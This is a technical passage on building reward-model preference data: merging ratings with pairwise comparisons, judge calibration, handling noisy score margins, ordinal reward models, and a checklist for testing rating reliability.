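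Researchers in image and video quality have combined ratings and comparisons in a single model for some time. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) treats a rating as the true quality plus the rater's bias plus random error, treats comparisons as Bradley–Terry outcomes, and estimates the qualities that best explain both. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) found a nearly linear relation between average ratings and comparison-based quality. That would justify treating the steps between image ratings as equal, but the relation may not be linear for a judge that gives most chatbot responses a 5.

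Such a model also has to know how accurate each kind of judgment is. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) derives this from the share $P$ of random pairs that comparers order correctly. Assuming normal distributions,

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between true and perceived differences. If comparers are right 80% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.81, and true differences vary about 1.9 times as much as the noise (in variance). At 70%, the ratio is only about 0.5. For chatbot responses nobody knows the true order, so a developer would have to use the majority verdict of a larger group instead.

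Comparisons are most useful for items that ratings don't clearly separate. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) collects them only for images that the ratings left ambiguous, and keeps the order of the rating categories fixed. For preference data, that would mean comparing the tied pairs. Ratings still help set the overall level of the scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used several methods to turn experts' comparisons of aesthetic quality into scores. Two methods anchored to ratings differed by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale, while pairs of methods with at least one unanchored differed by 0.34 to 0.52 points, despite ranking the items similarly.

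A developer can ask an AI comparer for the probability that A is better than B. When Landesberg tried this, the stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for probabilities read from the model's tokens. Asking for the probability is useful when a judge's token probabilities are unavailable or badly calibrated.

### Doing without the margin

The simplest way to avoid bad margins is to drop pairs with small gaps, since those are the most likely to have the wrong winner. For this purpose, TrustJudge counts a pair as a tie if the two expected scores differ by no more than a set tolerance, and Wang, Song and colleagues recommend a small positive value. However, dropping small gaps also removes many pairs of closely matched, high-scoring responses, the kind that produced the best models in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A safer rule might keep a pair with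 a small gap if the same response wins in two independent rounds of rating.

A developer can also keep only the order of the two ratings and train with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. This works for single ratings, but the order of averaged attribute scores still depends on assuming equal steps between ratings and fixed weights for the attributes. A developer can avoid both assumptions by keeping only pairs in which the chosen response scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one, because no positive weights could reverse their order. However, this discards every pair that involves a trade-off, so the model would learn nothing about how to weigh honesty against helpfulness.

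A developer can also train a regression model to predict the ratings directly, without forming pairs. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, this worked about as well on RewardBench as training on stated preferences. Because the model learns from many similar responses, its predictions average out some of the noise in individual ratings and can fall between whole numbers. The usual squared-error loss still treats the steps between ratings as equal, and the model will also learn any bias the raters share.

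*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* avoids the equal-step assumption during training. Its reward model outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 9, and training increases the probability that the chosen response's score is the higher of the two:

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sum_{s} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t < s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t).$$

This formula uses only the order of the scores, so renumbering them in the same order changes nothing. To give the scores an absolute meaning, the researchers used labels of good, normal or bad to steer each response towards the matching part of the scale. This barely affected average accuracy on four benchmarks, which went from 70.4 to 70.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.1 to 73.8 for a 72-billion-parameter one. The labels may still be worth collecting if a developer needs an absolute threshold.

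### Checks for a dataset builder

Most of the faults described above are detectable before anyone trains a model:

| Check | What to do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Count tied pairs and tied top scores within each prompt, and calculate the effective number of levels | Few levels in use, or many ties that people can separate |
| Repeat ratings | Rate about 200 responses again, with stored answers switched off | Repeat ratings differ by nearly as much as paired responses do |
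| Prompt changes | Add typos or line breaks to the judge's prompt, or swap in synonyms | Scores move although the responses are the same |
| Shared responses | Have all raters score a common set | Averages or spreads differ between raters |
| Relabelling test | Train on the same pairs with differently spaced ratings | Results depend on the numbering |
| Direct comparisons | Have people compare a sample of rated pairs in both orders | Wider gaps don't win more often |

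Rating the same response twice shows how much of a typical margin is random error, because the difference between the two ratings contains as much random error as a derived margin. If repeat ratings differ by 0.7 points on average and paired responses by 0.8, most of the typical margin is noise. Repeat ratings don't reveal errors that a judge makes every time, so the padded-copy test for length bias is still needed.

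In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fit a graded response model to a judge's scores under four versions of the same prompt. They consider a judge reliable enough if more than 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflects real differences, and if the spread of quality within each rating varies by less than 10% between versions. A judge can pass both tests and still disagree with people, so they then compare its ratings with human ratings.

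A builder could directly compare 100 pairs of responses from each of four groups: those rated 5 against 4, 3 against 2, 5 against 3, and 3 against 1. With 100 pairs per group, the standard error of each win rate is at most 5 percentage points. If the higher-rated response wins much more often at a gap of 2 than at a gap of 1, and about equally often at the top and bottom of the scale, the raw margins are a reasonable measure of how consistently it wins. If the win rate also depends on where the gap falls on the scale, the calibrated values should replace the raw differences. If the win rate is about the same in all four groups, the builder should publish the winners and leave the margins out of the loss.
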